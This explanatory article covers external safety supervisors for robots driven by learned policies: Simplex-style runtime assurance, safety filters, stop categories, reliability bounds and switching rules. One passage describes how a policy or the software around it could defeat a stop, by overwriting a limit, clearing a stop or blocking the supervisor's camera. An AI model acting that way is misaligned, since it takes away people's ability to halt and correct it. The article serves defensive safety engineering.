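# External safety supervisors and stop mechanisms for learning robots

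## A robot run by a learned policy, and what sits around it

An external safety supervisor is a system outside the software that drives a robot. It can change the robot's commands, hand control to something simpler, or stop the robot. Factories have used crude versions for decades, such as interlocks that stop a robot when someone opens the gate to its cell. Supervision has become harder to get right since robots began to use learned policies, which are trained models that turn observations into robot commands. Nobody can establish what such a model will do in a new situation by reading it line by line. Engineers therefore surround it with a second system whose behaviour they can establish, and let that system override the model.

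Learned policies now control arms, wheeled robots, humanoids, drones and cars. Many newer policies for arms are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the sponge into the basket" and output robot actions. An arm run by a VLA is a good first example because its parts are easy to tell apart.

### From camera to motor

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical laboratory set-up: a single research arm (a Franka Emika Panda) with a two-fingered gripper, and two cameras, one on the wrist and one viewing the scene from outside. The policy receives both images, the current joint angles and the instruction. About 15 times a second it outputs an action, which on this robot is a small displacement of the gripper and a width for the fingers. For example, an action might move the gripper two centimetres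 forward and one down, with the fingers open.

A low-level controller, an ordinary program with no learning in it, converts that action into motor commands. It runs 1,000 times a second, each time comparing the arm's position with its target and calculating what each joint must do to correct the difference. The motor drives, which are power electronics, turn the result into current. Brakes in the joints hold the arm up when the current is off.

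The controller runs about 67 cycles for every action from the policy. If the gripper moves at half a metre per second, it travels half a millimetre between controller cycles and more than three centimetres between actions. Camera updates are often even further apart, because many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot executes the first few before the policy processes new images. At 15 actions a second, a robot that executes eight actions from each chunk relies on old images for about half a second, while the gripper travels about 27 centimetres. A person can put a hand on the table in that time, so a supervisor meant to respond to the hand needs to run at its own rate, independent of the policy's.

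An external supervisor can intervene at four points in the robot's chain of control. The first is the proposed action. Huang and colleagues placed their supervisor there, so it checks every action before the robot executes it. The second is the trajectory, the path the arm will follow over the next few moments. The supervisor can slow the arm along this path without changing its shape. The third is the drives, where the supervisor can cap the speed or remove the motors' torque altogether, a function called safe torque off. The fourth is the power supply, where a contactor (a heavy electrical switch) opens to cut power to the drives, and the brakes close.

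A supervisor placed further down the chain needs less information about the task but intervenes less precisely. For example, a check on the action can steer the gripper around a mug, while a contactor can only switch power on or off.

### Correct, take over, stop

Whatever the point of intervention, a supervisor has three kinds of response.

A supervisor can correct the policy's actions. A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, usually the closest it can find, and the policy continues from the resulting state. The filter on the Franka arm encloses the gripper in one ellipsoid and the obstacle in another, and changes the commanded motion only where the two ellipsoids would otherwise meet.

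The supervisor can take over from the policy by temporarily giving control to a fallback controller, a simpler controller that engineers have checked in advance. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built this for a drone that patrols a city, and tested it in simulation and on real drones. A fast, uncertified controller flies the drone most of the time. When a collision threatens, a slower, certified controller takes over and brings the drone back to a comfortable distance from danger, and then the fast one resumes. Choosing when to switch is a separate problem, covered in its own section below.

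The supervisor can instead stop the machine. A sensor or a monitored limit triggers a protective stop automatically, while a person triggers an emergency stop through a dedicated device, typically a red button. Standards also sort stops into categories by whether and when the power goes off. Stopping suits an arm bolted to a table much better than a drone in flight, which is one reason Desai and colleagues needed a second controller.

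The three responses overlap somewhat. A filter that scales every action down to zero has in effect stopped the robot. Designers can also put all three on one machine, using the stop if the other two fail.

### How a policy comes by its behaviour

Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers a "leader" arm by hand, the robot copies the motion, and a computer records images and movements together. Huang and colleagues trained each policy on 200 such demonstrations per task. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the policy π, in a given state *s*, produces an action *a* with roughly the same probability as the demonstrator would.

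The policy therefore has little to guide it in situations that no demonstration covered. For one set of demonstrations, the researchers left obstacles on the table but out of the robot's way, so the demonstrator never had to avoid anything. They then put an obstacle in the robot's direct path and ran two tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia, 20 times for each combination of task and model. The robot hit the obstacle in every run.

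Reinforcement learning trains a policy without a demonstrator. The policy tries actions, a program scores the outcome with a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the policy fails often while learning, developers do much of the training in simulation and then move the policy onto the real robot. They can also penalise collisions during training. Huang and colleagues accept that this makes policies safer, but object that it sets no hard limit once the robot meets conditions outside its training scenarios, and that simulation never quite matches the real world.

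Robots usually do not go on learning after delivery. The policies on the Franka arm learned from stored recordings, and their parameters stayed fixed while the arm ran, so a near miss does not make such a robot more careful afterwards. Its behaviour changes when the developer trains and installs a new version. Robots that keep learning in use are technically possible and would be harder to supervise. Even when the policy is fixed between updates, an update can replace it overnight with one that the supervisor may never have been tested with.

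### Harm and task failure

A supervisor that never lets the arm move will prevent every collision the arm could cause, but the robot will also never complete its task. Safety and task success therefore need separate scores.

The sponge task shows that a robot can avoid collisions and still rarely complete its task. Without a filter, the π0.5 policy trained on those demonstrations, which included no obstacle avoidance, put the sponge into the basket in 6 of 20 runs and hit the obstacle in all 20. With the filter, the same policy hit nothing but finished the task only once. Neither the completion count nor the collision count shows both effects, so Huang and colleagues also report a safe success rate, the share of runs in which the robot completes the task without breaking a safety limit. This rate was 0% without the filter and 5% with it. Twenty runs is a small sample, but the filtered robot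 clearly performed poorly.

The discussion below covers safety failures, such as collisions, that a supervisor is meant to prevent. Preventing task failures, such as dropping a sponge, is left to the policy.

### Safety functions and performance levels

Safety engineers divide a machine's protection into safety functions, each a specific reaction to a specific event, and rarely grade the whole machine as safe or unsafe. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, a complete definition of a safety function includes the triggering event, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, the time allowed for reaching that state and the conditions for a restart. An instruction such as "Be careful near people" is therefore too vague, but a definition could begin with "When the guard door opens, the drives stop within 300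 milliseconds" (an illustrative figure).

Physical components have to carry out the safety function. In the door example, *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) divides the function into a sensor that monitors the door, a logic unit and the drives. Any of these can fail, possibly without anyone noticing until the door opens and the machine keeps running. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts a failure as dangerous if it prevents the safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to do so.

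The performance level grades a safety function by how rarely this happens. It comes from the standard ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), and it runs from a, the weakest, to e. Level d, which will come up repeatedly, corresponds to an average of between one in ten million and one in a million dangerous failures per hour:

10⁻⁷ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁶

where PFH is the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour. For one robot running around the clock, that is a dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years. For a fleet of a thousand such robots it is roughly one to nine a year. A dangerous failure is not yet an accident, since somebody has to need the function while it is out of order. And the figure describes only the safety function. A policy could propose a dangerous movement every minute and the stop that guards against it could still reach level d.

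The rates of the parts add up, which can surprise designers. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a door to an area with five drives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensor, the logic unit and each drive have a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The seven parts total 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just over the limit for level d. If only two of the drives can hurt a person standing at that door, the designer may define the function around those two without changing the hardware. The function then has four parts, which total 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well within the limit.

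The required level depends on the risk. The standard provides a decision tree with three main questions: how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues apply it to a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator reaches under the blade all day, could lose a hand and has virtually no chance of pulling back in time, so the tree gives level e. If the operator had a realistic chance of pulling back, it would give level d.

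None of this was designed for learned policies. ISO notes that most of the standard is based on stationary factory machines, although it does not exclude other machines. DGUV points out that the software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

### Where the idea came from

The history of external stop mechanisms starts with the interlocked guard door. An interlock lets a machine run a hazardous operation only while a condition holds, such as the door being closed, and its only response is to stop the machine. It works the same way whatever the machine is making. The European standard EN 954-1 of 1996 covered the control circuits for such devices. ISO adopted it as the first edition of ISO 13849-1 in 1999 and has revised it three times since.

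The idea of taking over control came from a different concern, the risk of upgrading software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, a 1995 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a factory that refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had brought production down. The usual protection at the time, having several computers vote on each output, did not help. If only a minority of the computers are upgraded, the old version outvotes the new one, and if a majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version brings down the whole system.

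Their alternative was the Simplex architecture, in which new, untrusted software runs the plant while a trusted controller stands by to take over. The two can issue different commands as long as both meet the plant's requirements. Sha and colleagues compared this to an airliner's oxygen mask, which is not as good as a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the scheme to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

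By 2008, the idea had a slogan, "using simplicity to control complexity", and a prominent example in the Boeing 777 (Sha, 2008, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*). The 777 has a complex flight controller of its own and a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. Sha also applied the idea to components that nobody could verify even in principle, such as a hospital patient with a button that releases morphine. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

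The same approach extends easily to learned controllers. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, expected machine learning to make such protection more important, and Desai and colleagues used learned controllers as the untrusted component. One of these controllers flew a drone around a figure of eight, following the loop closely on some flights and straying dangerously on others. This is close to the best case for a supervisor, because the controller is useful enough to keep but too erratic to run unsupervised.

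The biggest change since then is in how much the supervisor's design assumes. The 1995 design assumed that the state of the plant could be observed. The drone's supervisor had a map of every obstacle, none of which moved, and there was no wind. The filter on the Franka arm starts without a map and has to find the obstacle in a camera image before it can keep the gripper away.

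## Why the safety controller is kept separate from the policy

Engineers give four main reasons for putting the safety controller outside the learned policy. A small controller is easier to verify, testing alone cannot show that a large network is safe enough, separate parts don't necessarily fail together, and a stop mechanism is unreliable if the policy can alter it. Some of these are better reasons for adding a second layer of protection than for keeping that layer separate. Others argue instead that safety belongs in the policy's training.

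### A small controller can be verified

Verifying a program means showing that it meets a stated property on every possible input. For a very small program, this can be done by testing every input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a 32-core computer could do this within 24 hours for a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on/off flags, which have 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible combinations. A simple speed monitor could be about this size. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has far too many possible inputs to test this way. It often takes two images at once, and a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million bits, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

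Mathematical proof can handle larger programs than brute force, but neural networks remain difficult to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids verifying them. A decision module stores a sequence of commands that would keep the system safe indefinitely, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping. It accepts a new command only if a new safe sequence comes with it, and otherwise carries out the stored one. Because the system starts with a safe sequence and the module replaces it only with another safe one, there is always one to follow. In simulation, neural networks flying F-16 aircraft caused a collision without the module. With it, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

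The proof holds whatever the networks output, provided the decision module is correct and has an accurate model of how the system moves. That requirement is reasonable for aircraft, but for an arm working next to a person, the module also needs a model of what the person might do, which is much harder to get right.

A verified controller can also enforce the wrong rule. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a 1997 incident on American Airlines Flight 903. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so proving that it did would not have helped.

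It is also unclear how far to trust proofs in practice. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects evidence on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The argument for keeping the safety controller small still seems sound, but it does not yet show that the controller must be separate, because a short check could run inside the policy's own program. A proof about the check would then hold only if nothing else in that program could overwrite the check's memory or delay it.

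### Testing takes too long

Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for *T* hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at rate λ would pass it no more than 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing with 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below one per million hours, the upper limit of performance level d, requires 3 million failure-free hours, or about 342 robot-years. At 99% confidence, it requires 4.6 million hours. Showing that the rate is below one per ten million hours, the lower limit of level d, requires about 3,420 robot-years at 95% confidence.

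A fleet of a thousand robots running around the clock would shorten the wait to 3,000 hours, or 125 days. However, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that the result covers only the version tested, on the same hardware and in the same kind of use. Any software change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. A developer who retrains the policy every month would collect about 730,000 hours per version from this fleet, which would support a claim no better than about four failures per million hours.

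Daniels and Tudor would go further and reject most such statistics for software. The formula works only if the chance of failure is the same every hour, which is often false. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for about 35,000 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also object to fleet hours, since running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about the second hour. Littlewood and Strigini disagree about the statistics because they think uncertainty about failures is unavoidable and probability is the natural way to express it. On either view, 342 robot-years looks like a minimum.

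Simulation can accumulate test hours much faster than real robots can. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but it is then uncertain whether the simulator and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Contact is a weak point in robot simulation. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that the simulator used in *SafeVLA-Bench*, a benchmark covered below, calculates contact once per time step and so smooths out brief, hard impacts.

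The 3/λ bound applies to a supervisor as much as to a policy. The supervisor's advantage is that engineers can support it with other evidence, such as proof, and can leave it alone when the policy changes. Littlewood and Rushby give a formula for how much this helps:

rate of uncaught dangerous failures ≤ M + F × P

Here *F* is the rate at which the main system (for a robot, the policy) breaks a safety requirement, *P* is the probability that the monitor has any flaw that could make it miss a violation, and *M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share. The bound is cautious because it treats a flawed monitor as missing every violation.

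Littlewood and Rushby consider *P* = 1/1,000 plausible for a simple monitor. If *M* were zero, the policy could then fail once per thousand hours and the system would still achieve an overall rate of one failure per million hours. Showing that the policy fails no more often than that takes 3,000 failure-free hours, compared with the 3 million needed without the supervisor.

This is probably the best quantitative case for an external supervisor, but it assumes a fairly good policy. Littlewood and Rushby had highly reliable aircraft systems in mind. If a policy made one dangerous movement an hour, the bound would be one uncaught failure per thousand hours, and the policies on the Franka arm hit the obstacle in every unfiltered run.

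### Separate parts need not fail together

Two systems that each fail once in a thousand demands will usually fail together more often than once in a million, because some situations are harder than others for both. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, each system has a separate 10% chance of failing in those, and neither fails in the rest. Each then fails once in a thousand demands, but both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or once in ten thousand, which is a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

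Daniels and Tudor recount a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than expected if their failures were independent. Hatton later estimated from the same data that three programs voting by majority were still five to nine times as reliable as one. Diversity therefore helps, but much less than multiplying the programs' failure rates would suggest. A robot supervisor that used a second neural network to find obstacles would probably struggle with many of the same cases as the policy, such as glass doors and low sun.

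A very simple supervisor can partly avoid the problem. Littlewood and Rushby argue that its design either contains a flaw or does not, and that knowing when the policy failed does not make a flaw more or less likely. They can therefore multiply *F* by *P*. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so its designers had to show only that it fails at most once per thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that one might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

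The multiplication leaves out common-cause failure, in which one event disables both layers. *M* includes that risk. Suppose the policy and the supervisor use the same camera, and glare hides a person from both once per 100,000 hours. Then *M* is ten per million hours, ten times the upper limit of level d, and no improvement to the supervisor's logic can bring the bound below ten per million hours. A shared computer has a similar effect, because the supervisor stops running if the policy's software crashes the operating system. For this reason, Mehmood and colleagues suggest isolating unverified controllers on dedicated hardware.

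The part that a safety monitor shares with the system it monitors can be hard to notice. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 cut out over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that two computers managed the fuel and the healthier one was supposed to send commands to the pumps, but its faults left it unable to send anything. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could issue a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Although the monitor had its own hardware, the state of the system it was monitoring still determined whether anyone received its warning.

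Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers muted the alarm to avoid false warnings, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the levels better. The same trade-off exists for robots. A supervisor with its own simple sensors often knows less about the scene than the policy does, so it may make more false stops.

### A stop that the policy can alter

Most VLAs output only movements, so they cannot edit a safety limit directly, but the software around them often can. A policy update may overwrite the file that contains the supervisor's speed limit, or a program on the robot's main computer may have permission to clear a stop and restart the drives. A model that writes and runs its own code has more ways to change limits or clear stops, intentionally or not. A policy can also interfere without changing any software, for example by moving the arm in front of the supervisor's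 camera.

The A340 case suggests that the safety controller should be kept separate whether or not trained agents learn to resist interruption. The aircraft's fuel computers had no goals, but their status signal still silenced the alarm. The section on what overrides do to the policy discusses whether trained agents learn to resist interruption.

### What "outside" has to mean

People often use "external" loosely to mean any check outside the neural network. The arguments above hold only if six things are separate, and engineers can test each separation by trying to break it.

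| What to separate | Test of independence |
|---|---|
| Processor | Crash or overload the policy's computer. The supervisor must still react in time. |
| Sensors | Cover or falsify each sensor the policy uses. The supervisor must still detect the hazard or stop the robot. |
| Power | Cut the policy's supply. The supervisor must keep working. Then cut the supervisor's supply. The robot must go to a safe state. |
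| Update path | Install a new policy. The supervisor's program and limits must be unchanged. |
| Write access | From the policy's computer, try to raise a limit, mute a sensor and clear a stop. Every attempt must fail. |
| Final authority | Command full speed from the policy during a stop. The drives must ignore it. |

A filter that runs on the policy's computer and uses the policy's cameras would fail most of these tests. It could still prevent many collisions, but engineers should not count it as an independent layer.

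Some limits are much easier to separate from the policy than others. Each drive can measure its own motor's speed and torque without any information about the scene. The *POSITRON Whitepaper*, drive maker Synapticon's account of its own product, describes a commercial design for humanoids that monitors limits in every drive and keeps the safety loop separate from the AI control. A rule such as "do not touch the person" needs a sensor that can find the person, so separating it from the policy takes a second set of sensors.

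### Training safety into the policy

The argument for training the policy on hazards is that it can then plan around them. A supervisor that checks only the next movement may stop the robot in front of an obstacle and leave it there. On the sponge task, the robot rarely finished when its actions were filtered.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, provide the best-known attempt at the alternative. They used constrained reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns reward for completing tasks but has a budget for safety violations:

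maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ b

where E is the average over runs and *b* is the budget. During training, an adjustable weight determines how much violations count against the reward, and it rises while the policy is over budget. The researchers set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, had settled at.

The training took place in simulated homes, drawn from a set of 150,000 generated scenes. The researchers included five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had moved out of the camera's view, fragile items close together, objects balanced precariously, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation added 1 to the cost of a run. The results for the three tasks were:

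| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

Across the three tasks combined, the cost fell by about 84%, and success rose slightly on each. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a low cost may also mean the run ended before the robot reached its goal, but the success rates make that unlikely to be the full explanation here. The policy's cost was also low on tasks designed to be nearly impossible, averaging 2.2 compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

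*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate which states are still recoverable and lets the policy pursue its task only in those states. It reports a 57% lower cost on average and a success rate 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's.

Ordinary training does not produce safe behaviour by itself. SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues, scores the safety of each simulated run on two existing benchmarks, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. Despite its name, it does not test SafeVLA. It defines eight kinds of violation, including contact above 200 newtons, pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it into a wine rack. A run counts as safe if it breaks none of the rules that apply.

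The evaluation covered 24 policies. Fifteen completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks but still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, between 38% and 56% of successful runs were unsafe, depending on the policy. Greater skill did little to improve safety. Among five kitchen policies tested on the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. These results come from simulations without people, but a small trial on a real arm also found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

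Fan and colleagues then used their scores for training. From 1,600 runs of π0.5, they made 607 pairs of successful runs. Both runs in a pair began from the same start, but only one was safe. They trained the policy to prefer the safe run. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repeats, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

In their tabletop tasks, contact force typically stayed above the limit for only one control step, with little build-up beforehand. A supervisor that waits for the force to rise would usually act too late, so preventing these impacts depends on approaching the object more gently, which the robot can learn in training.

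### Why training gives no hard limit

*VLSA* (2025), which proposes a filter for VLAs, makes the same objection as Huang and colleagues, that training sets no hard limit because nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is running. This seems right, since SafeVLA's budget limits only an average. With a budget of two violations per run, 99 clean runs followed by one with 200 violations would pass. Zhang and colleagues did check for extreme runs, and their worst had about 1/35 as many violations as FLaRe's worst, but a later run could still be worse than those they tested.

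The remaining rate is also high by the standards of safety functions. SafeVLA averaged 0.37 violations per pick-up run. If a run took five minutes (an illustrative figure), that would be four or five violations an hour. Most could be harmless bumps, and level d applies to safety functions rather than policies. Even so, that rate would be several million times level d's limit of one failure per million hours, and further reductions of 57% or 84% would not close the gap.

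Distribution shift raises these costs. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the scenes, the cost of picking up an object rose from 0.37 to 1.82, and the cost of fetching one rose from 8 or 9 (their tables disagree) to 15.3. Both are still well below FLaRe's costs under normal conditions, so much of the learned safe behaviour carried over. But that behaviour depended heavily on the training scenes. A version trained in single rooms without the five hazards had a cost of 5.01 on the object-finding task, nearly three times that of the full version.

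*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) also found, across 66 simulated scenarios, that changes to the layout or the images reduced safety far more than changes to the wording of the instruction. Weaker policies failed more dangerously and were no more cautious, so an operator cannot count on a confused policy to slow down.

### Separation or a second layer

The arguments from verification and testing mainly support a small component that stays fixed while the policy changes. This component could share a computer with the policy if the operating system kept the two isolated. Proving that an operating system does this is probably harder than adding a second processor, so in practice these arguments also indirectly favour separate hardware. The argument that separate parts need not fail together supports adding a second layer of a different kind from the policy. Putting a similar network with the same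 camera in a separate box would do little to stop the two from failing together.

Common-cause failure and write access are the arguments for separation itself. They seem decisive when a person's protection from injury depends on the supervisor, because neither better training nor better supervisor logic changes *M*.

Training is still worth doing. If SafeVLA's 84% reduction carried over to dangerous movements on a real robot, both *F* and *F* × *P* would fall by a factor of about six. But a developer who relied on training alone would again need 3 million failure-free hours, potentially for every new version of the policy.

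## Deciding when to take control from the policy

A supervisor that can take over from the policy needs a rule for when to do so. It must switch while the fallback controller can still prevent an accident, but not so early that the robot spends much of its time under a cautious controller that may never finish the task. The rules below are all variations on the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, and they differ mainly in how they establish that there is still time to switch.

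### One control period in Simplex

A Simplex system has three parts: an untrusted controller (here, the learned policy), a fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses which controller's command reaches the motors. In each control period, the module reads the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and predicts where the policy's command would take the robot. If the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe from there, the module passes the policy's command on; otherwise, it sends the fallback controller's command.

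Two sets of states matter here. The safe set contains every state in which the robot breaks no safety limit. For a robot approaching a wall, that means every state in which it is not touching the wall, including one where it is a centimetre away at full speed. The recoverable set, *R*, contains only the safe states from which the fallback controller can keep the robot safe from then on. More exactly, *R* lies inside the safe set and has this property:

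if *s* is in *R*, then f(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*

where β(*s*) is the fallback controller's command in state *s*, and f gives the state one period later. The module lets the policy's action *a* through only if f(*s*, *a*) is in *R*.

A robot that starts in *R* therefore never leaves it. In each period, either the policy's action has passed the check, so the next state is in *R*, or the fallback controller acts, which also keeps the next state in *R* by the property above.

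A supervisor that checks only whether the next state is in the safe set can take control too late, although that set is much easier to write down than the set of states from which a crash can still be avoided. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three states. The policy moves the system from the starting state to a second state, and the check allows this because the second state is safe. From there, both the policy and the backup controller lead to a crash. Checking more steps ahead does not solve the problem, because the path from the second state to the crash could always be longer than the look-ahead.

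An insulin pump's supervisor can take control too late even when the patient's blood sugar is still normal, because the dose that will make it dangerously low may already be in the body. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that a controller cannot take back an excessive dose and can at most turn the pump off.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller. It is smaller for a robot that can only brake than for one that can also steer around an obstacle, so the supervisor must take over earlier when the fallback controller is weak.

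### A robot driving at a wall

Suppose a robot drives at a wall at 1.5 m/s. Its fallback controller brakes at 2 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between the command to brake and the moment the brakes act. The distance it needs to stop is

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 m

A supervisor that waited for the edge of the safe set would act when the robot was one control period from hitting the wall. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the robot would then be 15 centimetres away. It travels 30 centimetres before its brakes begin to work, so it would hit the wall at full speed.

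Switching at 0.86 m is also too late, because the module checks only once per period. If the robot is just over 0.86 m away at one check, the policy stays in control until the next. Suppose it may accelerate at 1 m/s² during that time. The robot then travels 0.155 m and reaches 1.6 m/s before the module can react, so the switch must come at

0.155 + 1.6 × 0.2 + 1.6² / (2 × 2) = 0.155 + 0.32 + 0.64 ≈ 1.12 m

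This assumes the robot holds a steady speed while it waits for the brakes. If the policy's last command stays in force during the delay and the robot keeps accelerating, it needs 1.31 m to stop. The acceleration adds almost as much distance as the missed check did.

Phan and colleagues use the same braking formula for a simulated rover, and add 20 centimetres of clearance and 1 centimetre for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. They describe three ways to check a command. The module can shrink the recoverable set by the largest possible change in state over one period, and switch whenever the robot is outside the smaller set. It can simulate the command for one period and check whether the robot would stay in the recoverable set. Or, if the robot's motion is uncertain, it can calculate every state the robot might reach in that period and switch if any of them is outside the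 recoverable set.

The SOTER framework, which Desai and colleagues used for their patrolling drone, has a more cautious rule. Its decision module accounts for every command the policy could issue, not just the one it is proposing. It also looks two checking periods ahead, because the next check may be one period away and the fallback controller may wait up to another period to run. In their example program, the module runs every 150 milliseconds, so it looks 300 milliseconds ahead. For the robot at the wall, this rule would put the switch at about 1.38 m, unless the 0.2-second delay already includes the wait for the fallback controller.

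SOTER's check is consistent with the argument above because the set it uses, which Desai and colleagues call the safe set, is a recoverable set in the terms used here. They require that the fallback controller can keep the drone inside the set from every state in it. Defining the set as "not touching a building" would not meet this requirement.

One robot can have several such modules. The drone has one for planning its route, one for following it and one for the battery, which lands the drone when the charge runs low. The guarantees combine as long as no two modules control the same output.

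### Checking each plan instead of verifying the fallback

All of these rules need a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. The formula above is enough for a robot that brakes in a straight line, but not for many others. Mehmood and colleagues explain that engineers can derive both the fallback controller and the switching rule mathematically if the system's dynamics and limits are linear, but that no direct method exists otherwise.

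The Black-Box Simplex architecture checks individual plans while the robot runs. In each period, the fallback controller, which may be a neural network, builds a plan that begins with the policy's proposed command and is meant to end in a safe state, such as a standstill. If the plan fails the decision module's check, or the check takes too long, the robot instead carries out the next command from the last plan that passed. When only one command is left in that plan, the robot repeats it as long as necessary.

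Suppose the robot above is 1.20 m from the wall and the policy commands it to accelerate. The plan is to accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake to a stop, which takes 1.12 m, so the module accepts it. One period later, the robot is 1.045 m from the wall and moving at 1.6 m/s, and the policy commands it to accelerate again. Accelerating again before braking would take 1.23 m, so the module rejects the new plan and carries out the rest of the old one, which is to brake. Braking from 1.6 m/s takes 0.96 m, so the robot stops about 8 cm from the wall.

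The proof, outlined earlier, is by induction. A robot that has a safe plan in one period also has one in the next, even if the module rejects the new plan, because the remainder of a safe plan is still safe.

Engineers therefore don't need to verify the fallback controller in advance. If it produces bad plans, the decision module takes control from the policy more often, but the robot stays safe. However, the decision module has much more to calculate.

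Miller and colleagues say the guarantee holds only if the fallback controller can recover from every safe state. This condition seems too strict, since Mehmood and colleagues accept a plan only if it stays safe forever. But the condition would apply to a simplified version of their method that checked only the next few seconds. Finding a plan that stays safe forever is much harder for a walking robot, which may fall over if it freezes mid-step, than for a robot on wheels.

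A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof, but the robot would never do anything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result: the policy always keeps control if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the fallback controller always finds such a plan, and the module always accepts it. Their simulations suggest the method can stay fairly close to this ideal. When four aircraft flew towards each other, the original collision-avoidance networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, just above the 1,500-foot minimum, on much straighter paths. In a test with 12 robots crossing a circle, the module overruled the policy ten times and every robot still reached its target.

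Giving the policy this much freedom brings the robots close to the limit. The 12 robots had to stay at least 1.7 units apart, and the closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other. In the simulation with 15 aircraft, the closest pair cleared the limit by half a foot. The limit therefore has to include a margin for error, because the supervisor will let the policy use all the space beyond it.

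### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the module has an accurate model of how the robot moves. If the floor is wet, the robot approaching the wall might brake at 1.5 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in the model. The module would take over at 1.12 m, as designed, and the robot would still hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s. Engineers can instead set the model to the weakest braking they expect, so that the module takes over at 1.33 m. This protects the robot on a wet floor but makes it stop earlier than necessary on a dry one.

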